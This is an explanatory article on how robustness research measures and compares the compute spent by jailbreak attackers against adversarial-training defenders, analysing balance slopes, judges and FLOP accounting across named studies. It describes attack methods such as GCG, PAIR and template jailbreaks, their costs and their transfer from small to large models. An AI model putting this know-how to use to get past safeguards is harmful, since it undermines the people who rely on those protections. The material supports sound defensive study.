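# How Robustness Studies Compare Attacker and Defender Effort

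## What it means to compare attack effort with defense effort

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input created or altered to make the model misbehave. For example, it might cause a spam filter to let spam through, or a chatbot to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, which is called a jailbreak. Developers try to make models robust, meaning hard to attack. Both attack and defense take computing power, money and working hours, and researchers have begun to compare the effort each requires to learn whether attackers or defenders gain an advantage as models get larger and both sides put in more effort.

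Researchers compare attack effort with defense effort by plotting the effort an attacker needs against the effort the defender has already made, and seeing which is larger. They have to choose the unit of effort, the success rate that counts as a break, and whether to normalize the figures, and these choices can change which side seems to be winning.

### Attacks, defenses and what they cost

Most studies grade an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If an attacker tries 200 harmful requests and the model complies with 90, the rate is 45%. The name is a little misleading because the rate counts goals reached rather than successful attempts, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attacker who makes the same request fifty times and gets the model to comply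 once has succeeded on that request.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. With a spam filter this is easy, since the label is either right or wrong. With a chatbot, they often use a judge, which is a model that decides whether the attack succeeded, or a cruder check for stock refusal phrases. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one attack both ways in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and got a success rate of 96.0% with the phrase check and 2.7% with a judge. They read fifty of the responses and found that 31 contained neither a refusal nor an answer.

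The most important defense here is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. The developer attacks the current version of the model, adds the attacked inputs to a pool, and trains on a mixture of that pool and ordinary data. The developer then repeats the process with the new version, since inputs that fooled the old one may no longer work. Defense compute includes both the search for attacks and the training itself.

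The common unit for attack and defense effort is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOPs measure the amount of computation, not its speed. Running a model over text takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model forward. Processing a 100-token message with a billion-parameter model therefore takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOPs. The model's pretraining compute, the amount used for its initial training, is about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs for 300 billion tokens, or nine billion times as much.

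Quantities this far apart do not fit on an ordinary chart, so researchers use logarithmic axes, on which equal steps multiply a quantity instead of adding to it: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at equal distances. A straight line on such a chart is a power law. Write A for the attack compute needed to reach some fixed success rate and D for the defense compute already spent. Then

A = k × D^b, or equivalently log A = log k + b × log D.

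Here k sets the height of the line and b is its slope, called the balance slope. If b is 1, doubling the defense effort doubles the effort an attack requires. If b is 0.5, the defender has to quadruple its effort to double the attacker's.

### Why a single success rate says little about security

If an attack works on 30% of requests, how alarming that is depends on how hard the attacker tried. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p at 1%, 90 attempts bring the chance to about 60%. At 392 attempts it is 98%, even though the model is no weaker than before. Real attempts are often not independent, and some requests are harder than others, so the formula is unlikely to fit closely.

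The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. For a different evaluation, they found that just sampling fifty responses to each unmodified request achieved an 83% success rate against Llama 2 7B, a chatbot released by Meta. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that evaluation had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

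Changing the number of responses an attack may use per request can reverse a ranking. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack allowed up to 25 responses per request beat an attack allowed only one by 32 percentage points. When both were allowed five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also rearranged the first attack's search at the same time, so the change in allowance may not explain the whole difference. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that using the same test set and judge does not fix this problem, because each attack can still have its own search settings and budget.

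Older branches of computer security measure the effort an attacker needs to break in, which they call the work factor. Somebody typing one password every five seconds needs about 26 days to try all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, while a computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second. Both attackers eventually succeed, so a success rate of 100% describes either of them, but the password's owner needs to know which one to expect.

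Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the same idea to language models. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies only on the tenth. An evaluation that allows ten attempts scores both at 100%, which hides the tenfold difference in effort. Their measurements show a smaller difference of the same kind. One attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model family, and on 97% against the 7-billion version. But by the time it had succeeded on half of the requests, it had used an average of 15.5 trillion FLOPs per request on the small model and 38.9 trillion on the large one. Some of that gap arises because a larger model takes more computation to query.

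A work factor is easy to calculate when the attacker's only option is to try every key. But an attacker who finds a mistake in the password program can skip the guessing, and it is very hard to estimate how long finding such a mistake will take. This old weakness also applies to measurements of attacks on language models. The measured effort is that of the easiest attack anybody tried, and a cleverer attacker might need much less.

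### What happens when both sides spend more

A work factor describes one system at one moment. It doesn't show what happens if the defender and the attacker both double their spending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), a paper on military strategy and cybersecurity, addresses this question. For example, if two neighboring countries each double the size of their armies, invasion could become easier or harder. Knowing which country is ahead today is not enough to tell, because an arms race can make a safe country less secure or a badly exposed one more secure.

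Some earlier strategists treated the balance as a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defender's $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so $6 million must be just enough against $2 million, and $300 million against $100 million. On logarithmic axes, these pairs fall on a line with a slope of exactly 1, and there is no particular reason to expect real conflicts to lie on it.

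Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the single ratio with a function F(A, D), the degree of success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They derive two measures from it. Ratio-for-success fixes the level of success and divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that achieves it, so a higher value means an easier attack. Success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio of the investments and gives the attacker's expected success. They call it offensive scaling when a measure rises as the defender invests more, and defensive scaling when it falls.

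Their simplest illustration of why the balance would move is a border wall. A wall along half the border is worth little, since the attacker can concentrate on the gap, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value.

Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one. The two sides search independently, and the attacker can use only flaws the defender has missed. If the defender has spent D units, the attacker needs 10 / (10 − D) units to expect one usable flaw. When the defender has spent 1, 5, 8 or 9 units, the attacker therefore needs about 1.1, 2, 5 or 10 units, respectively. The ratio-for-success, which is the defender's effort divided by the attacker's, is 0.9, 2.5, 1.6 and 0.9 in these cases. By this measure, the attacker's position improves until the defender has spent five units and then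 gets worse, because few flaws remain for the attacker to find alone.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive, and think it is a reasonable starting assumption for many conflicts, though not all. For missile attacks on a warship, they expect scaling to favor offense throughout, because a defender probably cannot fill the air with enough interceptors to block every path. Their models do not settle whether adversarial training could ever cover all of a language model's weak points, which is an empirical question.

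The balance slope, b, determines how ratio-for-success changes as D grows. If A = k × D^b, ratio-for-success equals D^(1 − b) / k. When b is below 1, this ratio grows with D, so attackers gain when both sides scale up in proportion. When b is above 1, it shrinks and defenders gain. When b is exactly 1, it stays constant, which is the strategists' fixed ratio.

Garfinkel and Dafoe allow investment to be measured in resources such as dollars, capabilities such as armored divisions, or the utility each side gives up, and they consider none of these best for every purpose. Dollars are easier to count than utility, but connecting them to anything a strategist cares about can take further assumptions.

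### Three meanings of "crossover"

People who ask when the advantage will change sides may have any of three events in mind, and the three need not happen together.

The parity point is the level of effort at which attack and defense take equal effort. When the balance slope passes 1, proportional increases on both sides switch from helping one side to helping the other. In the model with ten flaws, the slope passes 1 at five units of defense, whereas attack and defense effort are equal at about 1.1 units and again at about 8.9. The projected size crossover is the model size at which the other side is projected to pull ahead. Researchers estimate it by fitting curves to the models they can test and extending those curves to larger models.

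An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the attack compute needed for a fixed success rate is A = 10 × N × √D, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the defense compute, measured in the same unit as A.

| Model size | Attack cost at D = 100 | Attack cost at D = 10,000 | Attack cost at D = 1,000,000 | Parity point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
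| 10 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

When a defender has put 10,000 units of effort into the 1-billion-parameter model, well past the parity point of 100 units, an attack takes a tenth as much effort as the defense. The balance slope is 0.5 in every row, which is below 1, so for any given model another doubling of effort on both sides always helps the attacker. With the same 10,000 units of defense, however, a 10-billion-parameter model takes as much effort to attack as to defend, and anything larger takes more effort to attack. Whether the advantage changes sides therefore depends on what is being compared. It passes to the attacker when effort on the 1-billion-parameter model rises above 100 units, and to the defender when model size rises above 10 billion parameters with defense effort held at 10,000 units. The slope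 favors the attacker throughout.

The size crossover also depends on the assumed defense effort for larger models. It is at 10 billion parameters if that effort stays constant at 10,000 units, and at 100 billion if it grows in proportion to model size.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found slopes below 1 at every model size studied, but still projected that defense could have the advantage on large enough models.

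### Constant factors and factors that vary with size

Much of the difference in how studies account for effort comes from multiplying it by some factor. It matters a great deal whether that factor is the same for every model.

If attack effort is higher by a constant factor c, perhaps because each break takes ten times as many queries as the study assumed, the whole line shifts upward, since log(cA) = log c + log A. The parity point moves, but the balance slope stays the same. In the example, a factor of ten moves the parity point of the 1-billion model from 100 units to 10,000. It also moves the size crossover at a constant 10,000 units from 10 billion parameters down to 1 billion, but a tenfold larger model still takes ten times as much effort to attack.

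Dividing attack effort by the number of parameters instead leaves the slope within each row at 0.5 but makes the three rows identical. This change in accounting alone removes the advantage that larger models had over smaller ones, along with the size crossover.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzed public adversarial-training data for Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes. The defense compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. All Pythia models trained on roughly the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to N. Defense compute as a fraction of pretraining compute therefore scales as N^−0.40, which means the fraction for a model ten times larger is only about 40% of the smaller model's. The paper's 95% interval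 for the 0.60 exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, and anywhere in that range, larger models need more defense compute in total but less relative to their pretraining compute.

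## How the main language-model study draws its curves

The study in which Howe and colleagues projected a possible long-run advantage for defense also used mainly Pythia models. The projection comes from one kind of chart, whose results depend on which models the researchers tested, how they counted successes and how they ran the training.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Pythia suits this work because its ten models share a design and training text and differ mainly in size. The researchers turned each one into a classifier by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small part that chooses between two labels. This removed some parameters, leaving 7.6 million in the smallest classifier and 11.6 billion in the largest. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on 20,000 examples of the task. They also used Qwen2.5 models with half a billion to 14 billion parameters.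 Qwen2.5 is closer to the models people use, but its training data is not public and it comes in fewer sizes.

Six of the seven tasks have two possible answers. The model judges whether an email is spam, whether a movie review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which of two is more harmless, whether two passwords match, or which of two words is longer. The seventh task, StrongREJECT, involves open-ended text. Qwen2.5 chat models receive harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o decides whether the models answered them.

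Howe and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model handled the input correctly before the attack. Otherwise a mistake could just mean that the model is bad at the task. The worst Pythia runs on the helpfulness task got about 61% of ordinary inputs right, so without this rule an attack that did nothing would have scored about 39% against them.

The rule works less well when a model is close to guessing. On the harmlessness task, the smallest Pythia model was right 59.4% of the time in its worst run, where guessing would give 50%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 19% and got another 41% right by luck. Roughly two thirds of its correct answers were then lucky, and an attack can probably overturn those with little effort. The main chart avoids this problem because it uses the spam task, on which the smallest and largest models were both at least 98%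 accurate.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input and change nothing else. RandomToken, the baseline, adds 10 tokens and needs only the model's answers. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds 10, but it uses gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Each GCG iteration takes one gradient calculation and a batch of 128 trial inputs. BEAST adds 25 tokens, one per iteration, and does not need gradients from the model under attack. The main chart uses GCG, which the researchers ran separately on every input. This makes the attack stronger than searching for one string that works on many inputs, but the attacker has to repeat the search for each input.

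### What size does without adversarial training

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million parameters. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference.

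Some of this is due to chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier post from the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Pythia models saved at different points in the last 3% of pretraining, all for the same task. The copies differed a lot in how easily attacks fooled them. Chance differences like these could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes even of increasing it tenfold. Each Pythia size had only one pretraining run, so the researchers could not average over several.

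Extra attack compute had a much more regular effect. Against every model, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker spent more.

### The training loop

Howe and colleagues follow the usual adversarial training loop. In each round they add 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from 20,000 ordinary examples, and save a copy of the model.

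After r rounds, the pool holds 200 × r attacked examples. The researchers use all of them until there are more than 800. From then on, they draw 800 attacked examples for each round's set of 1,000, favoring recent attacks and those the model handles worst.

The training attacks also get longer, from 8 GCG iterations at the start to 64 at the end. With attacks of a fixed length, the researchers found, a model soon resists nearly all of them, which leaves it little to learn from. In round r of a run with R rounds, the number of iterations is

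8 + 56 × r/R.

R depends on the model's size. The researchers wanted to spend similar amounts of compute at every size, so they gave a 1-billion-parameter model 8 rounds, smaller models proportionally more and larger models proportionally fewer. But they set a minimum of 5 rounds and a maximum of 60. Without these limits, the smallest model would have had about a thousand rounds and the largest less than one.

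The limits undo much of the equalizing. The compute for one round is roughly proportional to the model's size, so the complete run for the largest model takes well over a hundred times as many FLOPs as the run for the smallest. Relative to pretraining compute, however, the smallest model gets roughly ten times as much adversarial training as the largest.

The table applies the published formulas to the two extremes.

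| Round | Attacked examples in the pool | Attacked examples among the 1,000 used | Attack iterations, smallest model (60 rounds) | Attack iterations, largest model (5 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 11 | 42 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 13 | 64 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 800 | 36 | run has ended |
| 60 | 12,000 | 800 | 64 | run has ended |

### Fewer rounds, more computation

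On several tasks, adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, while accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. The robustness also held against attacks of 128 iterations, twice as long as any used in training.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness. Howe and colleagues call this better sample efficiency, because each round uses the same number of examples. But the strength of the training attacks differed between models, as the table shows. Over the first five rounds, the attacks totaled 208 iterations per example attacked for the largest model and 54 for the smallest. Some of the larger models' faster progress per round may therefore come from stronger training attacks. Stronger attacks probably don't explain all of it, because larger models also improved faster in the 2024 post,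 where Howe and colleagues trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters against 10-iteration attacks.

Throughout the study, larger models took more FLOPs to become as robust as smaller ones, even when they needed fewer rounds. For example, a model that is ten times larger and needs a third as many rounds still takes more than three times as many FLOPs to train.

As the 2024 post points out, attacked examples are scarce when people have to write the attacks by hand, and a large model makes better use of them. In this study a program generates the attacks, so FLOPs are a better measure of the defender's effort than the number of attacked examples.

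### How to read the balance plot

The chart that compares the two sides has one curve for each model. To place a point on it, Howe and colleagues do the following:

1. They take the copy of the model saved after some round of adversarial training.
2. They add up all the compute spent on adversarial training so far, including the search for attacked examples. This gives the horizontal position.
3. They attack that copy and find how many iterations it takes to succeed on 2% of inputs, interpolating where the rate jumps past 2% between two iterations. The compute this takes per input gives the vertical position.
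4. They divide both amounts by the model's pretraining compute, so that an attack of a given number of iterations sits at the same height for every Pythia model.

The researchers repeat this for the later rounds, plot the results on logarithmic axes, and join the points. Points further right represent models that received more defensive effort, and higher points represent models that take more effort to attack.

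The main chart covers the spam task and nine Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters, but omits the 11.6-billion-parameter model. Its defense axis is marked from 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute. Attacks use far less compute. In another of the study's charts, which shows the same models after a little adversarial training, the labeled attack amounts are one ten-millionth and one millionth of pretraining compute.

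Each dashed gray line on the chart has a slope of 1 and marks a fixed ratio between the two sides' compute, like the strategists' 3:1. If a defender has used a thousandth of a model's pretraining compute and an attack on one input takes a millionth, the defender has used 1,000 times as much as the attacker. That ratio is the same everywhere on the dashed line through that point.

The study's appendix calls every line of slope 1 a "parity line", but only one of them marks equal effort by attacker and defender. Even that equality is odd, because the chart compares the effort of a whole training run with that of an attack on a single input.

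### What the curves show

Every curve is flatter than the dashed lines, so the balance slope is below 1 for every model in the chart. Attackers therefore gain when both sides double their compute, which is what Howe and colleagues mean when they write that offense has the advantage.

The second finding is that the curves for larger models tend to lie higher and further to the left. For the same share of pretraining compute spent on defense, a larger model takes a larger share to attack. It also reaches a given level of resistance with a smaller share spent on defense. The researchers argue that this matters more in the long run than the slope of any one curve, because attacks will eventually take more compute than defense if larger models and more adversarial training keep moving the curves up and to the left. They do not name a model size at which this would happen, and in the published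 abstract they say only that it "might".

Larger models need more FLOPs to become robust, but their curves move to the left because the horizontal axis shows those FLOPs as a share of pretraining compute. Canale's reanalysis also found that larger models need more FLOPs but a smaller share of their pretraining compute.

The projection is less certain than the slopes. Each curve has a slope below 1, but defense overtakes attack only if the shift continues well beyond 6.7 billion parameters. Each Pythia size also comes from a single pretraining run, so some of the spacing between the curves could be due to chance. This is less of a concern here than for models without adversarial training, because in the 2024 post the trend with size became much cleaner once adversarial training began.

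The study's claims about model size are also in some tension. Howe and colleagues report that large and small models gain proportionally from adversarial training, so a large model that starts out more robust keeps its lead but does not extend it. Yet they also conclude that adversarial training becomes increasingly effective as models grow, and they base their hope of an eventual defense advantage on that conclusion. If large models mostly keep an initial lead, the case for the projection depends on that lead continuing to grow with model size, and the tests before adversarial training showed no reliable trend of that kind.

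### Attacks the model has not trained on

The main chart's setup favors the defender in one respect, since the model trains against the same type of attack it later faces. Howe and colleagues also tested models against a different type of attack from the one used in training.

Training against GCG protected models of every size well against BEAST, a weaker attack. The models had more trouble when the added string moved. In training, it always came at the end of the input. When the researchers placed it 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving. When they placed it at the start, no model reliably kept its robustness. That last test took a lot of compute, and they ran it only once per model.

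The balance slopes are worse for the defender in these tests than in the main chart. This would make sense if some of what the model learns in each extra round applies only to the training attack. In that case, the defender puts effort into the whole round, but only the part that carries over helps against a slightly different attack.

Large models coped better with the 90% test, which is encouraging for defense. However, the attack with the string at the start is still GCG with the same 10 tokens, and real attackers can choose where to put the string, so the failure there suggests that the main chart measures resistance to a rather narrow kind of attack.

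### How the conclusion changed between 2024 and 2025

The July 2024 post covered only Pythia models, on four tasks and under two attacks, and it used adversarial training only on models of up to about 1 billion parameters. It had no chart of attack compute against defense compute. Howe and colleagues reported that larger models became robust in fewer rounds and seemed to plateau at greater robustness. They warned that small models might catch up given the same compute budget, and left compute efficiency for later.

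Three months later, one of the co-authors presented a chart of the two sides' compute in a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024). Gleave described a slope of about 1, meaning that to double the compute attackers need, a defender has to double the compute used for adversarial training. But the two axes were on very different scales, with defense taking orders of magnitude more compute than attack. Gleave called the balance "still very offense dominated" and thought that model size changed it little, because larger models are both harder and more valuable to exploit.

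In the 2025 paper, the slope is below 1 in every case, so doubling the defender's compute no longer doubles the compute the attacker needs. But the shift between models of different sizes, which had not changed Gleave's overall verdict, is now the reason to think that defense could eventually win. Howe and colleagues still mention that larger models are more attractive targets, which the chart cannot take into account because its axes show only compute.

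Gleave and the paper also base their conclusions that offense has the advantage on different comparisons. Gleave mostly compared how much each side spends, while the paper compares how fast that spending grows. A more efficient method of adversarial training could shrink the first advantage without changing the second.

Some smaller claims changed as well. The paper's answer to the question about compute efficiency is unfavorable to larger models. In the 2024 post, training against RandomToken gave useful protection against GCG only on the larger models. In the 2025 paper, the small models benefit more, with GCG's success rate against them falling from above 95% to below 75%. The earlier test used 10 iterations of GCG and the later one used up to 128, which may explain much of the reversal, since a defense that stops a short attack can give little protection against a long one.

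### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Howe and colleagues worked mostly with classifiers, for good reasons. Success is easy to score, and even tiny models can learn to detect spam, so the comparison can span three orders of magnitude in size. Companies also use classifiers to filter harmful content, so their robustness matters in its own right. But the study provides much less evidence about models that write text, which are the ones jailbreaks target. On StrongREJECT, only the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the harmful requests before any attack, and those models span less than a fivefold range in size. The researchers ran their adversarial training only on classifiers, so there is no balance curve for a chatbot.

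Howe and colleagues also tested only one form of adversarial training, which uses a lot of compute to search for text that makes the model fail. Other researchers have developed methods that use less compute by disturbing the numbers inside the model instead. Howe and colleagues think such a method could change the slopes in the defender's favor.

Whether using less compute would change the curve's slope depends on which rounds the savings come in. If every round's compute fell by the same factor, the whole curve would move left and its slope would stay the same. But GCG's search grows from 8 iterations to 64 over a run, while the number of training examples per round is constant. A method that avoided the growing search would save the most compute in the later rounds. If it still made the model equally robust, the right-hand end of the curve would move left the most, making the curve steeper.

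The study tests adversarial training on its own, whereas developers of leading models probably combine several safeguards, such as separate models that check inputs and outputs. The researchers suggest measuring how much each safeguard adds as attackers and defenders both increase their effort. An attacker may need a single input that gets past every safeguard, and the study's curves don't estimate how much effort that would take.

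## Counting both sides in computing operations

Both axes of the balance plot are FLOP counts. Researchers usually estimate these by multiplying the amount of text each model processes by its parameter count and a standard number of FLOPs per parameter, so the total depends on which models and text they include.

### The standard rules

For a model with N parameters and a text of T tokens, a forward pass, which runs the model over the text once, is usually counted as 2NT FLOPs. Training adds a backward pass, which takes 4NT, for a total of 6NT. An attack that uses gradients also needs a backward pass, to work out how changes to the input would change the output.

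The training rule, which multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, reproduces an official example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the European Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and the rule gives the same answer. Another of the Commission's examples converts 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips into 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs. That is about 490 trillion operations per second from each chip, roughly half its advertised maximum, so this kind of estimate requires a guess about how busy the chips were.

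The rules are inaccurate for some models. The smallest Pythia model has 14 million parameters, and replacing its output layer leaves 7.6 million, so that layer had about 6.4 million. The table that turns input tokens into numbers is the same size, but looking up a token takes no arithmetic, so only about 1.2 million of the remaining parameters are used in multiplication. If N includes the table, 2NT overstates the operations in a forward pass about sixfold for this model, but by only about 2% for the largest Pythia model.

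Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar problem because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, so N should be about 13 billion.

### What each side consumes

An attack can use queries to the target model, gradients from it, calls to a helper model that proposes new attempts, and calls to a judge. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) count every model the attack relies on, including the helper and the judge, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. The amounts below, in trillions of FLOPs, follow from the standard rules and assumed text lengths.

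| What the attack uses | Target with 1 billion parameters | Target with 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One query, 500 tokens read and written | 1 | 100 |
| One gradient on a 100-token input | 0.6 | 60 |
| One GCG iteration: a gradient plus 128 trial inputs of 100 tokens | 26 | 2,600 |
| One call to a 7-billion-parameter helper, 1,000 tokens | 14 | 14 |
| One call to an 8-billion-parameter judge, 2,000 tokens | 32 | 32 |

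The compute needed to run the target grows with its size, while the compute for the helper and the judge stays the same. Which of two attacks needs less compute can therefore change with target size, even if the models resist each attack equally well. Suppose one attack needs 4 target queries and 26 helper calls per request, and another needs 40 target queries and no helper. If all calls are equally long and the helper has 7 billion parameters, the attack without a helper takes fewer FLOPs against targets below about 5 billion parameters, and the attack with the helper takes fewer against larger targets.

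For the defender, Howe and colleagues recorded the forward and backward passes in each round of adversarial training. The search for attacked examples dominates the total. Training on 1,000 examples of T tokens takes about 6,000NT FLOPs. Attacking 200 examples with 8 GCG iterations each takes about 420,000NT, which is 70 times as much. With 64 iterations it is about 560 times as much. (This assumes inputs of equal length and attacks that run for every scheduled iteration.)

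Nearly all of the defense compute in the balance plot goes to running the same attack that the attacker runs. If the researchers had misjudged the compute per GCG iteration by a constant factor, both axes would be off by almost the same factor. Every point would move along a line of slope 1, and neither the balance slope nor the ratio between the two sides would change. The study's appendix is also slightly inconsistent, with one passage giving a constant 1,000 training examples per round and another saying the number increases, but this hardly matters because training is a tiny part of the total either way.

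Caching can make a bigger difference. A model can save its intermediate results for the text before a change. If an attack changes 10 tokens at the end of a 500-token message, the model has to process little more than those 10 tokens in each new trial. If the 10 tokens are at the start, it has to process the whole message again, about fifty times as much text. This is why Howe and colleagues' test with the string at the start took so much compute. Multiplying 2N by the length of the message gives the same count in both cases.

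### Measuring risk against FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues based *Risk Under Pressure* on this kind of count. They tested ten fairly small models: four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 from successive training stages, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and three Qwen3 models. They ran GCG and two other attacks against most of them. PAIR needs a 7-billion-parameter helper model, while JailBroken needs only ready-made templates. An 8-billion-parameter judge checked the response after every attempt, and the attack stopped at its first success or after ten attempts.

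For each model and attack, one study plots risk, the share of requests broken so far, against the average FLOPs used per request. It summarizes each curve with two figures. Compute to 50% risk is the average FLOPs used per request by the time the attack has broken half of the requests. Average efficiency is the risk achieved per trillion FLOPs.

On JailbreakBench, one of the study's two sets of harmful requests, dividing one half by the compute to 50% risk predicts the average efficiency to within about a fifth wherever both figures exist. Average efficiency is therefore most useful when an attack never breaks half of the requests. Neither GCG nor PAIR broke half of them against Tulu 3 after its first round of instruction training, but PAIR was still seven times as efficient as GCG.

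The best argument for counting FLOPs is that an attempt can take much more compute in one attack than in another. All three attacks had a 100% success rate within ten attempts against the version of Tulu 3 without any instruction training, but GCG used 6.4 times as much compute as the templates to break half of the requests. FLOPs also let researchers add up the compute used by the target, the helper and the gradient calculations without specifying which chips the attacker owns.

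The curves can show changes that a single success rate does not. One Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was tested in an ordinary version and a version with extra safety training. Under PAIR, the safety-trained version was easier to break than the ordinary one at low compute but harder at high compute. GCG reached 50% risk only against the safety-trained version, after 189 trillion FLOPs per request. The researchers attribute this to the extra training's use of attacks written in ordinary language, which GCG's are not.

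FLOP comparisons are most convincing between versions of a model that are the same size, because a forward pass takes the same number of FLOPs in each. Against Tulu 3, the templates needed 51.8 trillion FLOPs to succeed on half of the JailbreakBench requests after the first round of instruction training, 37.1 trillion after the next stage and 27.3 trillion after the last. That drop is hard to explain unless the model became easier to break. The researchers also treat GCG's rise from 482.9 trillion FLOPs against one version to 494.1 trillion against the next as notable, but that difference is too small to support the claim, because the 95% intervals extend more than 20 trillion either side of each figure.

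### How much of the size effect is the price of a bigger model

Comparisons between model sizes are harder to interpret. On HarmBench, the study's other set of requests, GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the half-billion-parameter one. The templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects strongly against GCG but little against templates.

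Most of GCG's twentyfold increase comes from the compute needed to run the larger model, based on splitting the total with the study's per-step formula.

| | Half-billion model | 7-billion model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to 50% risk, trillions of FLOPs | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Approximate cost of one GCG step, trillions of FLOPs | 13 | 200 | 15 times |
| Average steps per request | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 times |

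The attack needed about half a step more to succeed against the larger model. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in operations per step accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in the attack's total operations.

Howe and colleagues found much the same when they attacked Qwen2.5 classifiers. Models of different sizes took similar numbers of iterations to attack, though the larger ones always took more FLOPs. Larger Pythia models did take more iterations, so the lack of a clear size effect may be particular to Qwen2.5.

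But GCG broke fewer requests against the larger Qwen2.5 chatbot. After ten steps it had broken 73% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 99% against the half-billion model. The compute to 50% risk depends on the half of the requests that break most easily, and those broke quickly at either size. Size helped mostly on the more resistant requests, which have little effect on this metric. JailbreakBench gave a similar result. Between the 3-billion and 7-billion models, the compute to 50% risk rose about 2.5 times, roughly in line with model size, while the success rate after ten steps fell from 79% to 67%.

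An attacker has to spend those extra FLOPs if the search for an attack runs on the target itself, but sometimes the search can run on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and then used them against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The attacks succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. These rates are much lower than for attacks developed on the target itself, but they show that some attacks can succeed without a search on the large model.

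### The cost of the judge

The templates' 2.8-fold increase is surprising given these figures. A template attack consists of queries to the target, and a query of a given length takes about 15 times as many FLOPs on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the half-billion-parameter one. The total rose only from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion FLOPs per request, so much of it must have come from computation that is the same for both models. If the attack needed the same number of attempts on both models, this fixed part is about 7 trillion FLOPs per request, and the target accounts for about 1 trillion on the small model and 16 trillion on the large one.

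The judge is the obvious candidate, but an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 2,000 tokens would use 2 × 8 billion × 2,000, or 32 trillion, FLOPs. That is nearly four times the reported total for the small model and more than the total for the large one.

The study's appendix sets lower limits on what the judge reads. It sees at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the response, together with its instructions, and it writes at most 64 tokens. At about four characters per token, that comes to at most 1,000 tokens or so, or 16 trillion FLOPs. The fixed part of 7 trillion would cover only about 440 tokens, of which the instructions alone take up roughly 300. The judge may have read mostly short responses, or the reported totals may leave out some of its work. The appendix does not break the totals down, so it is hard to tell which. (The judge also ran at reduced numerical precision,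 which makes it cheaper to run but does not lower the count.)

The measured effect of model size depends heavily on how researchers count the judge's compute. With the same estimates for the target, the templates' compute rises about 15-fold between the two sizes if researchers leave the judge out, 2.8-fold as published, and only 1.9-fold if each request includes a full judge call of 1,000 tokens. That 15-fold rise is not far from GCG's twentyfold one. The success rates after ten attempts support the study's claim that size helps more against GCG than against templates better than the compute figures do, since the templates still succeeded on 94% of requests against the large model.

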